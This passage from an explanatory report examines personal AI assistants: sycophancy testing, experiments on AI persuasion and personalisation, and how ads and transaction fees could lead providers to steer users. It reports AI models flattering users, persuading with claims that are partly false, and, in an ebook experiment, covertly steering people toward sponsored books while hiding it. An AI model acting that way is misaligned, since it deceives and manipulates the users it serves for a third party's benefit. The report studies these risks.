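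But in the takeaway example, a longer horizon makes changing the user worthwhile. The two cases differ in whether the user comes to regret what happened. Rewarding long-term retention should discourage advice that people eventually recognise as bad, such as advice that led to a failed booking or an embarrassing message. It doesn't protect the man who now loves takeaway, or someone who has adopted a false belief and is grateful for it. The participants who wanted to return to the sycophantic model are also evidence against relying on retention, although nobody tracked whether they did return.

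### What a flattery test can miss

Providers can also measure flattery directly and train against it. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and allow problems with a model's behaviour to block a release, even when users liked the new version. The unchanged result for GPT 5.1 suggests that memory doesn't have to make a model more agreeable. But that result only measures a change, so it doesn't show how much the model flattered people to begin with.

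Sharma and colleagues tested whether one of Anthropic's own reward models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, would correct for users' preferences. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 responses to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used the reward model's scores to select among them. Selecting more strongly for high scores didn't change the share of disempowering responses much, so the reward model didn't reproduce the bias in users' ratings, but it didn't filter out disempowering responses either.

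OpenAI describes its safety testing for big launches in public documents called system cards. A low average flattery score there would be reassuring evidence against the kind of general fawning seen in April 2025. It would be weaker evidence about a personal assistant if the test used a blank account, because Jain and colleagues found that several models became more agreeable once they had a user's history. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) suits personal assistants better because it tests whether an assistant can ignore, limit or update a stored memory as well as use it.

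Even a test with memory could miss behaviour that affects one user in fifty. Suppose an assistant flatters most users 5% of the time but flatters a susceptible 2% of users 90% of the time. Its average rate is 6.7%, close to the 5% of an assistant that treats everyone alike. To find the difference, a tester would have to give the assistant the user model of a lonely or dependent person and compare its advice with what it tells everyone else.

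## Does knowing a person make an AI more persuasive?

An assistant that slants its advice does little harm if nobody follows it. Researchers have now tested AI persuasion on tens of thousands of people, measuring both how persuasive an AI is with a stranger and how much more persuasive it becomes when it knows something about the person. We can infer little about the second from the first, although press reports sometimes treat them as the same.

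### How the experiments work

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot can increase support for a tax on sugary drinks. They ask participants how much they agree with the tax, from 0 to 100, then divide them into groups at random. One group discusses the tax with a chatbot that tries to persuade them to support it. A *control group* chats with an AI about something unrelated. Then everyone answers the question again. If the first group now averages 58 and the control group 50, the chatbot's effect is 8 percentage points. Random assignment makes large groups alike on average, so the conversation is the most likely cause of the difference.

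An average effect of 8 points could mean that everyone moved by 8 points or that one person in ten moved by 80, so it isn't the percentage of people who changed sides.

To measure what personal knowledge adds, researchers randomly give half the chatbots some facts about the participant and the other half none. The difference in persuasiveness between the two groups is the effect of the knowledge. Comparing an informed chatbot with a human, or with no argument at all, measures the combined effect of that knowledge and the AI's general skill at persuasion.

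Some studies report odds instead of points. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 30% chance is odds of 30/70, or about 0.43. Raising those odds by 80% gives about 0.77, which is a chance of 0.77/1.77, or about 44%, so the chance has risen by only 14 points. The same rise in odds takes a 10% chance to 17% and a 90% chance to 94%. An 80% rise in odds is equivalent to adding about 0.6 to the gap in utility in the choice formula from the first section.

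### How persuasive is an AI with strangers?

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Several of the researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI. On average, the conversations lasted nine minutes and moved opinions by 9.4 points. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in a discussion than in a single 200-word message.

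Larger models were somewhat more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, added about 1.6 points across all the models. Later summaries tend to repeat the figure 1.8, which comes from the open models that the researchers had tuned for conversation in the same way. For models that companies had tuned, the estimate was only 0.3 and could easily have been zero.

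The tuning made more difference. Two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a separate model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a person's mind most, and sent the participant that one. This raised a small open model from about 6 points to 9, level with the older version of GPT-4o. A provider could therefore make an assistant noticeably more persuasive in a routine update, and someone with far less money could do the same with a small open model.

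Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then set newer models against people who were good at persuasion and had strong reasons to try. Participants talked by text about British policy issues, and nobody told them whether their partner was human. Four experiments, including one on charitable giving, covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The effects on opinion were:

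| Persuader | Help and incentives | Change in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | £10 bonus for the best tenth | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | £140 an hour, a week's notice of the issues, prizes of up to £1,000 | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | Three hours of live practice, prizes of up to £1,000 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | Choice of issues, eight hours of paid research, prizes of up to £1,000 | 8.3 |
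| AI models | An instruction to argue with information | About 13 |

The debaters then spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place, but their results did not improve significantly. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

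The AI's advantage also held for a decision about money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average gift by about 21p and the canvassers by about 7p. The stake was small, but participants gave away real money rather than only changing an answer on a survey.

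*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled earlier studies and found insufficient evidence of an overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and people. Results varied widely between the studies, possibly depending on the subject and on how interactive the exchange was. The 2026 experiments are better evidence about assistants because they used recent models in live conversation.

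### Many claims, some of them false

Both teams concluded that the AI persuades largely by supplying a lot of information. In the 2025 study, telling the AI to use facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be persuasive. In the 2026 study, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. The number of claims strongly predicted which groups of persuaders, human or AI, would do best.

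Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. Across the 2025 study, a fact-checking model rated 81% of the AI's claims as accurate. But when the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to rely on facts, the share was 62%, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims, since explicitly telling a model to invent information did not make it significantly more persuasive.

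Participants in the 2026 study were poor at noticing false claims. Whether they felt lied to had almost no relation to the share of the persuader's claims that were false, and they felt they had learned something about as often from false claims as from true ones. The user of a personal assistant would probably do no better unless she checked its claims elsewhere.

### How long does it last?

The effects fade, but not completely. In 2025, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. For the later study, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of them had talked about policy. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision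 about donating.

One conversation with a stranger therefore rarely changes a person's politics for long. But a shift of 1.9 points that remains after most of a year is large for a 14-minute text conversation, and a personal assistant can raise the subject again.

### A 65% improvement?

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, directly tested whether knowing about a person makes a debate opponent more persuasive. They had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms, each against either GPT-4 or another person. Half the opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants gave their view on a five-point scale before and after the debate.

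GPT-4 with the six facts raised the odds of greater agreement by 81% compared with a human who had no personal information. Without them, it raised the odds by 22%, which could have been chance. Dividing one result by the other suggests that the facts raised the odds by roughly 49%. Human debaters who received the same facts did no better than those who didn't.

This is evidence that personal knowledge helps, but it is not strong. The comparison between GPT-4 with and without the facts had a *P* value of 0.04, meaning that if the facts made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in 25. Each version of GPT-4 took part in only 150 debates. The 81% figure, which combines the effect of the facts with GPT-4's general skill, has a plausible range of 26% to 161%. Small experiments that find a significant effect also tend to exaggerate its size, because a smaller measured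 effect would not have been significant.

An article in Daily Maverick makes a more dramatic claim, describing personalised AI content as "65 per cent more persuasive than messages from humans or from non-personalised AI", but doesn't name a study. The closest match is in the paper by Salvi and colleagues, who report that personalised GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time, leaving out ties.

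If that is the origin, the article mistook how often GPT-4 won for how much it persuaded people. The 64.4% figure restates the 81% rise in odds (1.81/2.81 = 64.4%). It means that GPT-4 won about 64 contests for every 36 it lost, whereas two equally good debaters would each win half. The figure also compares GPT-4 with humans; the same calculation for GPT-4 with and without personal facts gives about 60%.

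### Adverts that suit the reader

Older evidence for personalisation comes mostly from advertising. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) asked a language model to write one iPhone advert for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for someone "reserved and quiet". Participants said which advert they found more effective and took a personality test. More extraverted people tended to prefer the first advert. Results were similar for openness and conscientiousness, but not for agreeableness.

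The links were weaker when the team repeated the experiment with more people. For extraversion, the standardised effect fell from 0.40 among 120 participants to 0.29 among 471. In the larger sample, a person one standard deviation more extraverted than average rated the matching advert about 0.29 standard deviations higher. The effects largely persisted when participants learned that an AI had written the adverts to suit different personalities, so telling users about personalisation may do little to weaken its effect.

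*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* reported a similar pattern with real political adverts from Facebook. In samples of 440 and 804 people, participants found an advert more persuasive when its wording suited their openness to new experience.

Summaries of the field sometimes credit these two lines of work with a benefit of about 3 percentage points. That figure isn't comparable with the 9 or 13 points in the conversation experiments, because these participants were rating adverts, and someone can find an advert appealing without changing her mind about the phone. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) therefore treats the two outcomes separately. It cites experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality affected people's trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on what they donated. The discussions with GPT-5 described in the last section showed the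 same gap between how persuasive a model seemed and how much it persuaded people.

### The studies that found little

Other experiments found no benefit from personalisation, or a very small one. Hackenburg and Margetts used a language model to tailor political messages to people's demographic characteristics, but this didn't make the messages more persuasive. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they rejected the conclusion that personalisation can't work. They had tried one model and one way of prompting it, and thought their result might be a lower bound on the effect.

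In *Tailored Truths* (2025), a model that personalised its side of a debate shifted opinions by 0.48 of a point on the study's scale, compared with 0.78 for a model that argued plainly. The margin of error on the 0.48 figure was almost as large as the figure itself, so this doesn't prove that personalisation backfired. The most persuasive version combined personal details with invented statistics.

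The best evidence that the effect is small comes from the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, because it was so large. They tested three methods of personalisation. The simplest gave the model the participant's opinion on the issue and her written explanation of it. The other two also used nine details, including age, education, party and how sure she was of her view, either to train the model or to choose between its possible replies. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points, about a twentieth of the average effect of a conversation. No method added more than one point in any of the studies.

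This result is harder to dismiss than a failure with age and gender alone, because someone's own reasons for opposing a tax are about the most useful thing you could know if you wanted to change her mind. The team also tested appealing to the listener's moral values and drawing out her views before arguing. Both approaches adapt to the listener, and both did worse than a plain instruction to be persuasive.

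More recent evidence is still mixed. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested appeals for donations. Personalised appeals raised more than generic ones in its second study but not in its first. Appeals personalised for the wrong sort of person did consistently worse than both. An assistant with wrong information about its user could therefore be less persuasive than one with none. Assistants do make such mistakes. For example, ChatGPT recorded a fictional character's career change as a fact.

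### Can both sets of results be right?

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* suggests that some of the conflict between studies may come from differences in how researchers define and carry out personalisation. For example, an advert written for extraverts has little in common with a reply chosen using information about a person's opinions.

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, argues that it is more interesting to ask which kind of personalisation helps, and by how much, than whether it can help at all. A persuader who knows something about you can always ignore it and use the generic message, so the knowledge only adds options. This is true of an ideal persuader, but real models can choose badly among the extra options, as the appeals aimed at the wrong people show.

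The experiments also differ in how much the AI could say. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, while the models in the 2025 study could fill several minutes with evidence. The model's choice of argument matters more when it has room for only one, because one of 25 arguments will probably suit the listener anyway. The studies differ in too many other ways to establish this, but it would matter for assistants, which often make suggestions in a short notification.

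A conversation is also somewhat personal even when the model starts with no information about the user. If someone objects that a tax would hurt her corner shop, the model can respond to that concern. The 0.43-point figure therefore measures what *advance* knowledge adds to what people reveal as they talk. It doesn't show that a model would be equally persuasive if it ignored what they said.

In a single political argument with a stranger, a profile probably makes an AI more persuasive, but it adds much less than good arguments do. An advertiser could buy five of the six facts used in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues. None of these studies gave a model the information that Nadia's assistant has.

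### What a year of records might change

Whether better records would help depends on how much people differ in what persuades them. Suppose an assistant can word a suggestion in four ways. For each user, one wording works 40% of the time and the other three work 15% of the time, and the best wording varies from user to user. An assistant that picks at random succeeds about 21% of the time. If a few demographic facts raise its chance of picking the best wording from 25% to 30%, it succeeds 22.5% of the time, and only a very large experiment would detect the improvement. But an assistant that tries all four wordings on the same user over several months and records the results can get close to 40%.

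An AI could therefore gain little from knowing a person's demographics but a lot from knowing their personal history. But if the same wording works best on everyone, even a perfect history adds nothing. For political arguments, the evidence leans towards people responding in fairly similar ways. In the 2026 study, the AI's lead over human persuaders was significant in 45 of the 49 subgroups examined, and human persuaders who relied on stories or on their partner's values did no better than those who relied on facts. This evidence is indirect because it mostly compares AI with human persuaders, rather than testing which arguments work best on which people.

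The relevant facts may vary more from person to person in private decisions than in policy debates. The case for a tax is much the same whoever hears it, but the case for changing jobs depends on a person's savings, health and family, and an AI that knows none of these can offer only general advice. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) included such decisions by having some participants bring a real one of their own, such as whether to leave a job for a less stressful one. However, people know more about their own lives than about most policies, and the AI's lead in that study was somewhat smaller among participants who already knew more about the issue.

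Detailed records could also help manipulation more than honest argument. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) argues that personalisation does little harm in itself, and that tailoring a rational argument to the listener can even be a duty. Personalisation becomes dangerous when it makes manipulative tactics work better, for example when a model finds out who is prone to anxiety and frightens them. The large political experiments mostly tested open argument. Researchers can't ethically search a participant's old messages for a burglary that still frightens her and use it to sell her insurance, so experiments may underestimate how much personal knowledge helps a less scrupulous persuader.

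### Talking to the same person again

Repeated contact would probably make the effects last longer. Suppose that a conversation moves someone by 13 points and that 40% of any accumulated effect survives to the following month, roughly as in the 2025 study. If she has a similar conversation every month, the effect just after each one levels off at

$$\frac{13}{1 - 0.4} \approx 22 \text{ points}$$

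and falls to about 9 points before the next. Without the repetition, it would be close to zero by the end of the year. The calculation assumes that the tenth conversation works as well as the first, which is doubtful, since people run out of room to move and get tired of hearing the same case. But even if later conversations added much less, they could keep an earlier change from fading.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that future work study repeated conversations, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* recommends studies that follow people over time in ordinary life. The two-week study of American students described in the last section used real chat histories, but it measured how much the models agreed with the students, not whether the students changed their minds.

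Long use could raise or lower a person's trust in an assistant, and with it the assistant's power to persuade. The persuaders in the 2026 study were strangers to the people they talked to, and according to its discussion, messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective. Nadia may come to trust her assistant in a similar way after a year of good restaurant tips. But she has also had a year to notice its mistakes, and one piece of advice that obviously served someone else could make her doubt the rest. A provider that wanted to keep her trust would have to steer her rarely, or in ways she was unlikely to discover.

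Other differences suggest that the experiments overestimate how persuasive AI is in ordinary life. Participants were paid and spent a median of 14 minutes with the AI, which few people would voluntarily spend on an argument about tax policy. Moving a slider is also easier than changing jobs or insurers, which takes time and money. Outside an experiment, people also hear from friends and rival companies who disagree with the AI. Getting attention is easier for an assistant than for a political campaign, though, because the user has usually started the conversation and wants an answer.

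Finally, these experiments measure changes in opinion, so they would miss the kind of steering described earlier, in which the assistant books a hotel while Nadia is asleep. The booking wouldn't change her opinions.

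## How could a company profit from steering its users' choices?

A hotel that pays commission gives the provider a reason to prefer it, and a fairly small payment can change what the assistant books. Suppose Nadia wants a room in Leeds. After she has paid the bill, hotel X is worth $100 to her and hotel Y is worth $95. X pays the provider nothing, while Y pays a fee of $12. If the assistant scores each hotel by its value to Nadia plus the fee times some weight $w$, it picks Y when

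$$95 + 12w > 100, \quad \text{or} \quad w > \frac{5}{12} \approx 0.42$$

An assistant that gave Nadia's dollars twice the weight of the provider's ($w = 0.5$) would still book Y, which would score 101 against 100 for the alternative. A single $5 loss is hard for her to notice, but over 200 such choices she loses $1,000 and the provider collects $2,400.

Training that rewarded revenue could produce that weight even if nobody wrote it into the software, much as training on approval can produce flattery. At a weight of 0.5, the fee can only overturn a lead of less than $6, so Nadia would never end up in a much worse hotel. If both hotels paid $12, the fees would cancel out and the assistant would book X at any weight. The danger therefore depends heavily on how the provider gets paid.

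### Subscriptions and labelled adverts

A provider that makes its money from subscriptions has no reason to prefer Y, but it may want Nadia to upgrade as well as renew. Muse has a free tier and plans at $20 and $100 a month for heavier use, so Meta gains if the assistant finds enough extra jobs to push her over a usage limit.

Anthropic relies on subscriptions and business contracts for revenue. Its *Claude is a space to think* rules out adverts beside conversations and product placements that users didn't ask for. In its example of a user who has trouble sleeping, an assistant without adverts would look into stress, habits and the bedroom, while one that depends on adverts would also consider whether there is something to sell. Anthropic argues that even adverts kept separate from the assistant's answers give a provider a reason to keep people in the app, and that advertising tends to spread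 once a company has revenue targets for it.

Anthropic competes with companies that sell adverts, so this argument also helps its marketing. It may change the policy, and promises to explain why if it does. It also wants Claude to handle purchases from start to finish, at the user's request rather than an advertiser's. The post doesn't mention commission, and a booking that Nadia asked for could meet that condition and still earn the company a fee, although Anthropic says it wants giving a helpful answer to remain Claude's only incentive.

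OpenAI, by contrast, began testing adverts in ChatGPT in February 2026, for adults on the free and cheapest paid plans. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), adverts are labelled, appear separately from the answer and don't influence it. They don't appear near topics such as health or politics. Advertisers receive total views and clicks, but no conversations or personal details.

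These rules protect Nadia's privacy from the hotel, but the hotel can still benefit from what ChatGPT knows about her. OpenAI chooses adverts using the current topic, past chats, memory and earlier reactions to adverts, unless the user turns this personalisation off. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a language model that works out what a user intends over several turns and runs an auction among advertisers. This resembles the auction Chaudhary and Penn predicted, except that the winner gets a labelled space beside the answer rather than a recommendation from the assistant.

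ChatGPT's advertising business has grown quickly. OpenAI announced in October that over 100,000 advertisers had used it, up from 20,000 in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. In *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, OpenAI offers businesses a way to reach people as they "explore, compare and decide what to buy". It also reports early results, such as WeightWatchers winning customers for 15.3% less than it usually pays through search adverts. Infobae's *ChatGPT mostrará publicidad al crear imágenes* (2026) cautions that such figures come from a few advertisers and from measurement firms that want the channel to succeed.

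Labelled adverts give OpenAI little direct reason to recommend a worse hotel, but they make some conversations more profitable than others. A chat about planning a potluck can carry an advert for an enchilada kit, while one about a quarrel with a sister probably can't. If OpenAI ever trained ChatGPT to increase advertising revenue, the model could learn to bring up shopping more often without favouring any particular shop.

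### A fee on each purchase

Meta says that Muse, its personal AI agent, carries no adverts and keeps conversations out of Meta's advertising systems. Constantin (2026), in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*, writes that these protections are Meta's policy and are not built into the system, at least until the encrypted version arrives.

Zuckerberg plans to make money from purchases instead. At a conference on 23 September, he said Meta expected to profit by "taking a small fee from transactions", according to International Business Times Australia's *Meta Takes Muse AI Agent to 200 Million Small Businesses*. A month later, he told investors that Meta would build tools to charge businesses for sales that Muse helps to complete. Shopping was already the most common use of Muse, and the average purchase was $200. He expects Muse to earn more per American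 user than Meta's existing apps, which bring in several hundred dollars per American user each year, as Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* reports.

Meta has not published a fee rate, but at 3% it would earn $6 on the average purchase, so reaching the target of $300 a year per person would take 50 purchases, or $10,000 of spending. At 10%, it would take 15 purchases. Subscriptions could supply some of the money, since $20 a month is $240 a year. But a company with this target has good reason to want people to buy more through its assistant, or to charge some sellers more than others.

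Charging every seller the same percentage fee removes a company's reason to favour one seller over another at the same price, but the company still has a reason to favour more expensive options, and buying over not buying. A 5% fee earns it $7.50 on a $150 room, $12.50 on a $250 room, and nothing if Nadia stays with a friend.

Dina Powell McCormick, Meta's president, has also mentioned a fee for saving users money, which fits users' interests better. Meta says Muse negotiated one customer's cable bill down by $85 a month, and a share of that would reward Meta for something the customer wanted. But Meta could also earn more by overestimating what she would have paid otherwise, or by moving her to a cheaper plan that drops the channel she watches.

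### Paying to be the answer

Digiday's *Imagining the ad business hiding inside Meta's Muse* describes what adverts in Muse might look like. A user asks for a weekend hotel, and Muse names one near the river and lists a couple of "sponsored" alternatives underneath. Businesses can buy only a place among the alternatives, because users would have no reason to trust anything Muse told them if the answer itself were for sale.

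Businesses would most like to buy Muse's recommendation, which isn't for sale. Farhad Divecha, who runs a digital marketing agency, told Digiday that his clients now have several chances to reach a customer through Google and Facebook, but may soon have only one. Being the brand that Muse picks would then be critical.

Some of that money already goes to companies other than the assistant's provider. According to AdExchanger's *OpenAI's New Shopping Strategy; What Advertisers Are Thankful For*, Amazon has launched Conversational Briefs, a product that lets brands pay to affect what AI search tools produce. Time magazine sells adverts inside the stripped-down pages it prepares for AI agents, though Digiday notes that nobody has established what an agent does with an advert it reads.

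When OpenAI first added product suggestions to ChatGPT, it took no commission on sales, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI adds shopping features to ChatGPT Search*. Its help page used to say that partnerships did not influence the results, but OpenAI removed that sentence in November 2026, as Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Product Results May Be Influenced By OpenAI Partnerships* reported. The current page, OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, says only that product results "are not ads" and lists what goes into choosing them. The factors it lists for ranking sellers include availability, price, quality and whether the seller made the item, but not payment.

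Dropping a denial doesn't prove that anyone is paying. The old sentence may simply have become hard to defend, because shops can supply ChatGPT with product data directly and the shopping platform Shopify does so for its merchants. *ChatGPT Shopping Results Lean Hard On Product Feeds* (Southern, 2026) reported in September that more of ChatGPT's picks were coming from such sources. A shop might therefore gain from a partnership without paying for a place in the results. Southern's evidence is observational, so it can't show whether shoppers got worse products as a result. A proper test would give an agent the same products repeatedly and change only their order, labels or descriptions.

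OpenAI hasn't put adverts in Dots and doesn't use what a dot learns to target adverts elsewhere. But it hasn't ruled out adverts in Dots, according to Digiday's *OpenAI hasn't ruled out ads in 'dots', its always-on AI assistant*, published in December. Users must approve each purchase with a fingerprint or similar check, which should stop a dot from buying something they don't want but does less to prevent steering. Nadia would see hotel Y, find it acceptable and approve it.

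### Conversations that feed adverts elsewhere

A company can also profit from an assistant without slanting its advice. Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used conversations with Meta AI, its older chatbot, to choose adverts and posts on Facebook and Instagram. Someone who chats about hiking can expect more adverts for hiking gear. Fortune (2025) reported that the only way to opt out is to stop using the chatbot. The policy excludes the UK, the European Union and South Korea, according to The Independent's *Meta to target ads based on your conversations with its AI chatbot*. Meta says it leaves out sensitive subjects such as religion, health and political views.

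Meta AI had more than a billion monthly users when Meta announced the change. In EPIC's *Letter Calling for FTC Oversight and Suspension of Meta's AI Chatbot Advertising* (2025), 36 privacy, consumer and civil rights groups asked the US Federal Trade Commission to suspend the practice.

With this arrangement, Meta has no reason to recommend Y over X inside the chat. It does have a reason to keep people talking, for example by having the chatbot ask another friendly question about the trip. Meta's promise about Muse is valuable because the company has already made the opposite choice with another assistant. Financial pressure may make that promise harder to keep. Digiday reports that by the second quarter of 2026, Meta's capital spending, much of it on AI, took 98% of its operating cash flow, and that advertising funds most of this spending.

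| Source of income | What the provider gains from |
|---|---|
| Subscription | Renewals, upgrades and use of its own services |
| Labelled adverts | Time in the app and conversations about things to buy |
| Payment for a place in the answer | Recommending whoever pays most |
| Fee on purchases | More and dearer purchases, and the highest-paying sellers if rates differ |
| Adverts targeted elsewhere | Getting users to reveal more |

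### Selling books to two thousand people

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested how far an assistant could move people's choices if its provider told it to. The study recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read ebooks, and each chose one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. The software secretly picked a random fifth of the books to be "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

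Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Their detection score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, shown first with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
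| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Picking at random would give 20%, so listing sponsored books first on the search page made little or no difference. The chat format by itself also added little. Instructing the models to persuade caused the large jump, which was similar for all five models. Without that instruction, the models described sponsored and other books in much the same way.

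This is good evidence that separating adverts from answers matters. A provider that sells space beside a neutral answer can expect results like those in the second row of the table. If it lets advertisers pay to influence the answer itself, it can expect results like those in the third row, and doing so takes only a few lines of text that users never see.

The models rarely invented anything. They praised the sponsored books, but the strongest predictors that a reader would choose one were caveats about the other books and flat, brief descriptions of them, followed by tailoring the pitch to the reader. These are correlations, because the models chose their own tactics in each conversation, but they suggest that the models steered people mainly through emphasis, as in the example of Nadia's insurance.

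To measure whether people valued the books they had chosen, Salvi and colleagues also let them keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the groups, so the persuaded participants seemed about as attached to their books as anyone else. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 points in the three persuasion groups. The researchers call this drop modest, but it equals roughly one in seven of those who had initially kept their book.

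Steering people's choice of a hotel or an insurance policy would probably be harder than the experiment suggests. Most participants preferred a dollar to their book, so few of them can have cared much which one they picked. The sponsored books were chosen at random from the search results, so on average they suited readers as well as the others did. The study shows that a chatbot can determine which of several similar options people take, but it can't show how much worse an option they would accept or how much they would lose by being steered.

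### Do labels help?

The warning and labels lowered the share of people choosing sponsored books by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. This doesn't show that labels don't work, because the paper's standard errors mean the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1. The labelled group also took part two weeks after the comparison group, so other differences between the groups could have affected the result. Still, most people who were explicitly warned chose a sponsored book.

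Experiments outside shopping disagree about whether warnings reduce a chatbot's influence. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that telling people a chatbot intended to persuade them made it less persuasive about public policy. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,800 people discussed a real dispute with a chatbot that took their side. Warnings that it was sycophantic changed what they thought of it but didn't reduce its effect on them.

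One possible explanation is that a warning helps most when people know which way to correct for the bias. If a chatbot admits that it is arguing for a tax, the listener can discount its whole argument. But Nadia can't tell from a "Sponsored" label on hotel Y that the assistant has also played down hotel X.

### "Trust is the product"

Companies reply that steering would be bad business. People let an assistant into their email because they trust it, and a provider that sold its recommendations would lose that trust. OpenAI calls trust its "North Star" and says its measures of trust have stayed strong as adverts have spread. The ebook experiment partly supports this argument, since participants thought less of their choices once they learned about the persuasion, and the drop was larger after a chat than after a search.

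But users can only punish steering that they notice. In the experiment, 22% of people who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, compared with 15% when the chatbot hid its aim. A provider's trust surveys would miss steering that users didn't notice. OpenAI's figures are therefore reassuring about labelled adverts, but provide very little evidence about less visible forms of steering.

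How easily Nadia could notice the steering depends on what she is buying. If her assistant finds a kettle for $60 and the same kettle costs $45 elsewhere, she can find out with a quick search. But she never stays at the hotel she didn't book, and hotels vary for many reasons. Suppose the value she gets from a stay typically varies by $20 around its average (the standard deviation). She would need about 128 stays that the fee had influenced and 128 that it hadn't before a $5 gap reached twice its standard error, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. The provider could find the same gap almost immediately by comparing thousands of users.

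Steering may also stay profitable if some users become suspicious and leave. Suppose each user is worth $4,000 to the provider over the years, and steering them brings in the $2,400 from the hotel example. If users leave only after the provider has collected those fees, steering is profitable unless more than 60% of all users notice and leave. A public scandal would change this calculation, because one leaked instruction could alert every user at once. Most of the deterrent therefore comes from employees, journalists and researchers, who need some way to see what the assistant has been told to do. According to Infobae, a European rule will require OpenAI to publish, from January, a register of the adverts it has shown in ChatGPT, with their targeting and reach. This will help a little, but the register won't cover ordinary answers, where the most effective steering in the ebook experiment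 took place.

Nadia might also notice the steering and stay. If the assistant saves her $3,000 worth of time over those 200 choices and steering costs her $1,000, she is still $2,000 better off than with no assistant. She would do better with an honest rival if one exists and if moving to it and teaching it everything the old assistant knew costs her less than the $1,000 she would save.

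## Will a few companies control most people's assistants?

*Lock-in* is the cost of changing assistants, including the loss of what the old one had learned.

Suppose Nadia's assistant saves her five hours a month. A rival would save her six once it knew her equally well, but it would save only two in the first month and one more each month until it reached six. If she switched, she would lose six hours over the first three months. From the fifth month she would gain one hour a month, making up the loss by the end of the tenth. Many people wouldn't wait that long, so their current provider can let its service get somewhat worse, or steer them a little, without losing them.

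### Who has the users?

OpenAI claimed 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Muse is far smaller. Herrera (2026), in *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade*, reports that over 10 million people in the US and Canada had set it up by October. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, claims over 400 million customers for Alexa for Shopping, the company's own assistant, according to JawaPos' *Amazon dan Meta Bahas Pencabutan Blokir Muse* (2026). The companies count different things:

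| Service | Users | Who counts as a user |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.2 billion | Anyone who used it in a week |
| Meta AI | Over 1 billion (late 2025) | Anyone who used it in a month |
| Alexa for Shopping | Over 400 million | Customers who used it in the past year |
| Muse | Over 10 million | People in two countries who have set it up |

These numbers can't be turned into market shares, partly because many people use more than one service. If ten people all use ChatGPT and four of them also use Muse, ChatGPT reaches 100% of them but has 71% of the accounts (10 out of 14). If those four let Muse do their shopping, Muse's share of purchases could be larger than its 29% share of accounts.

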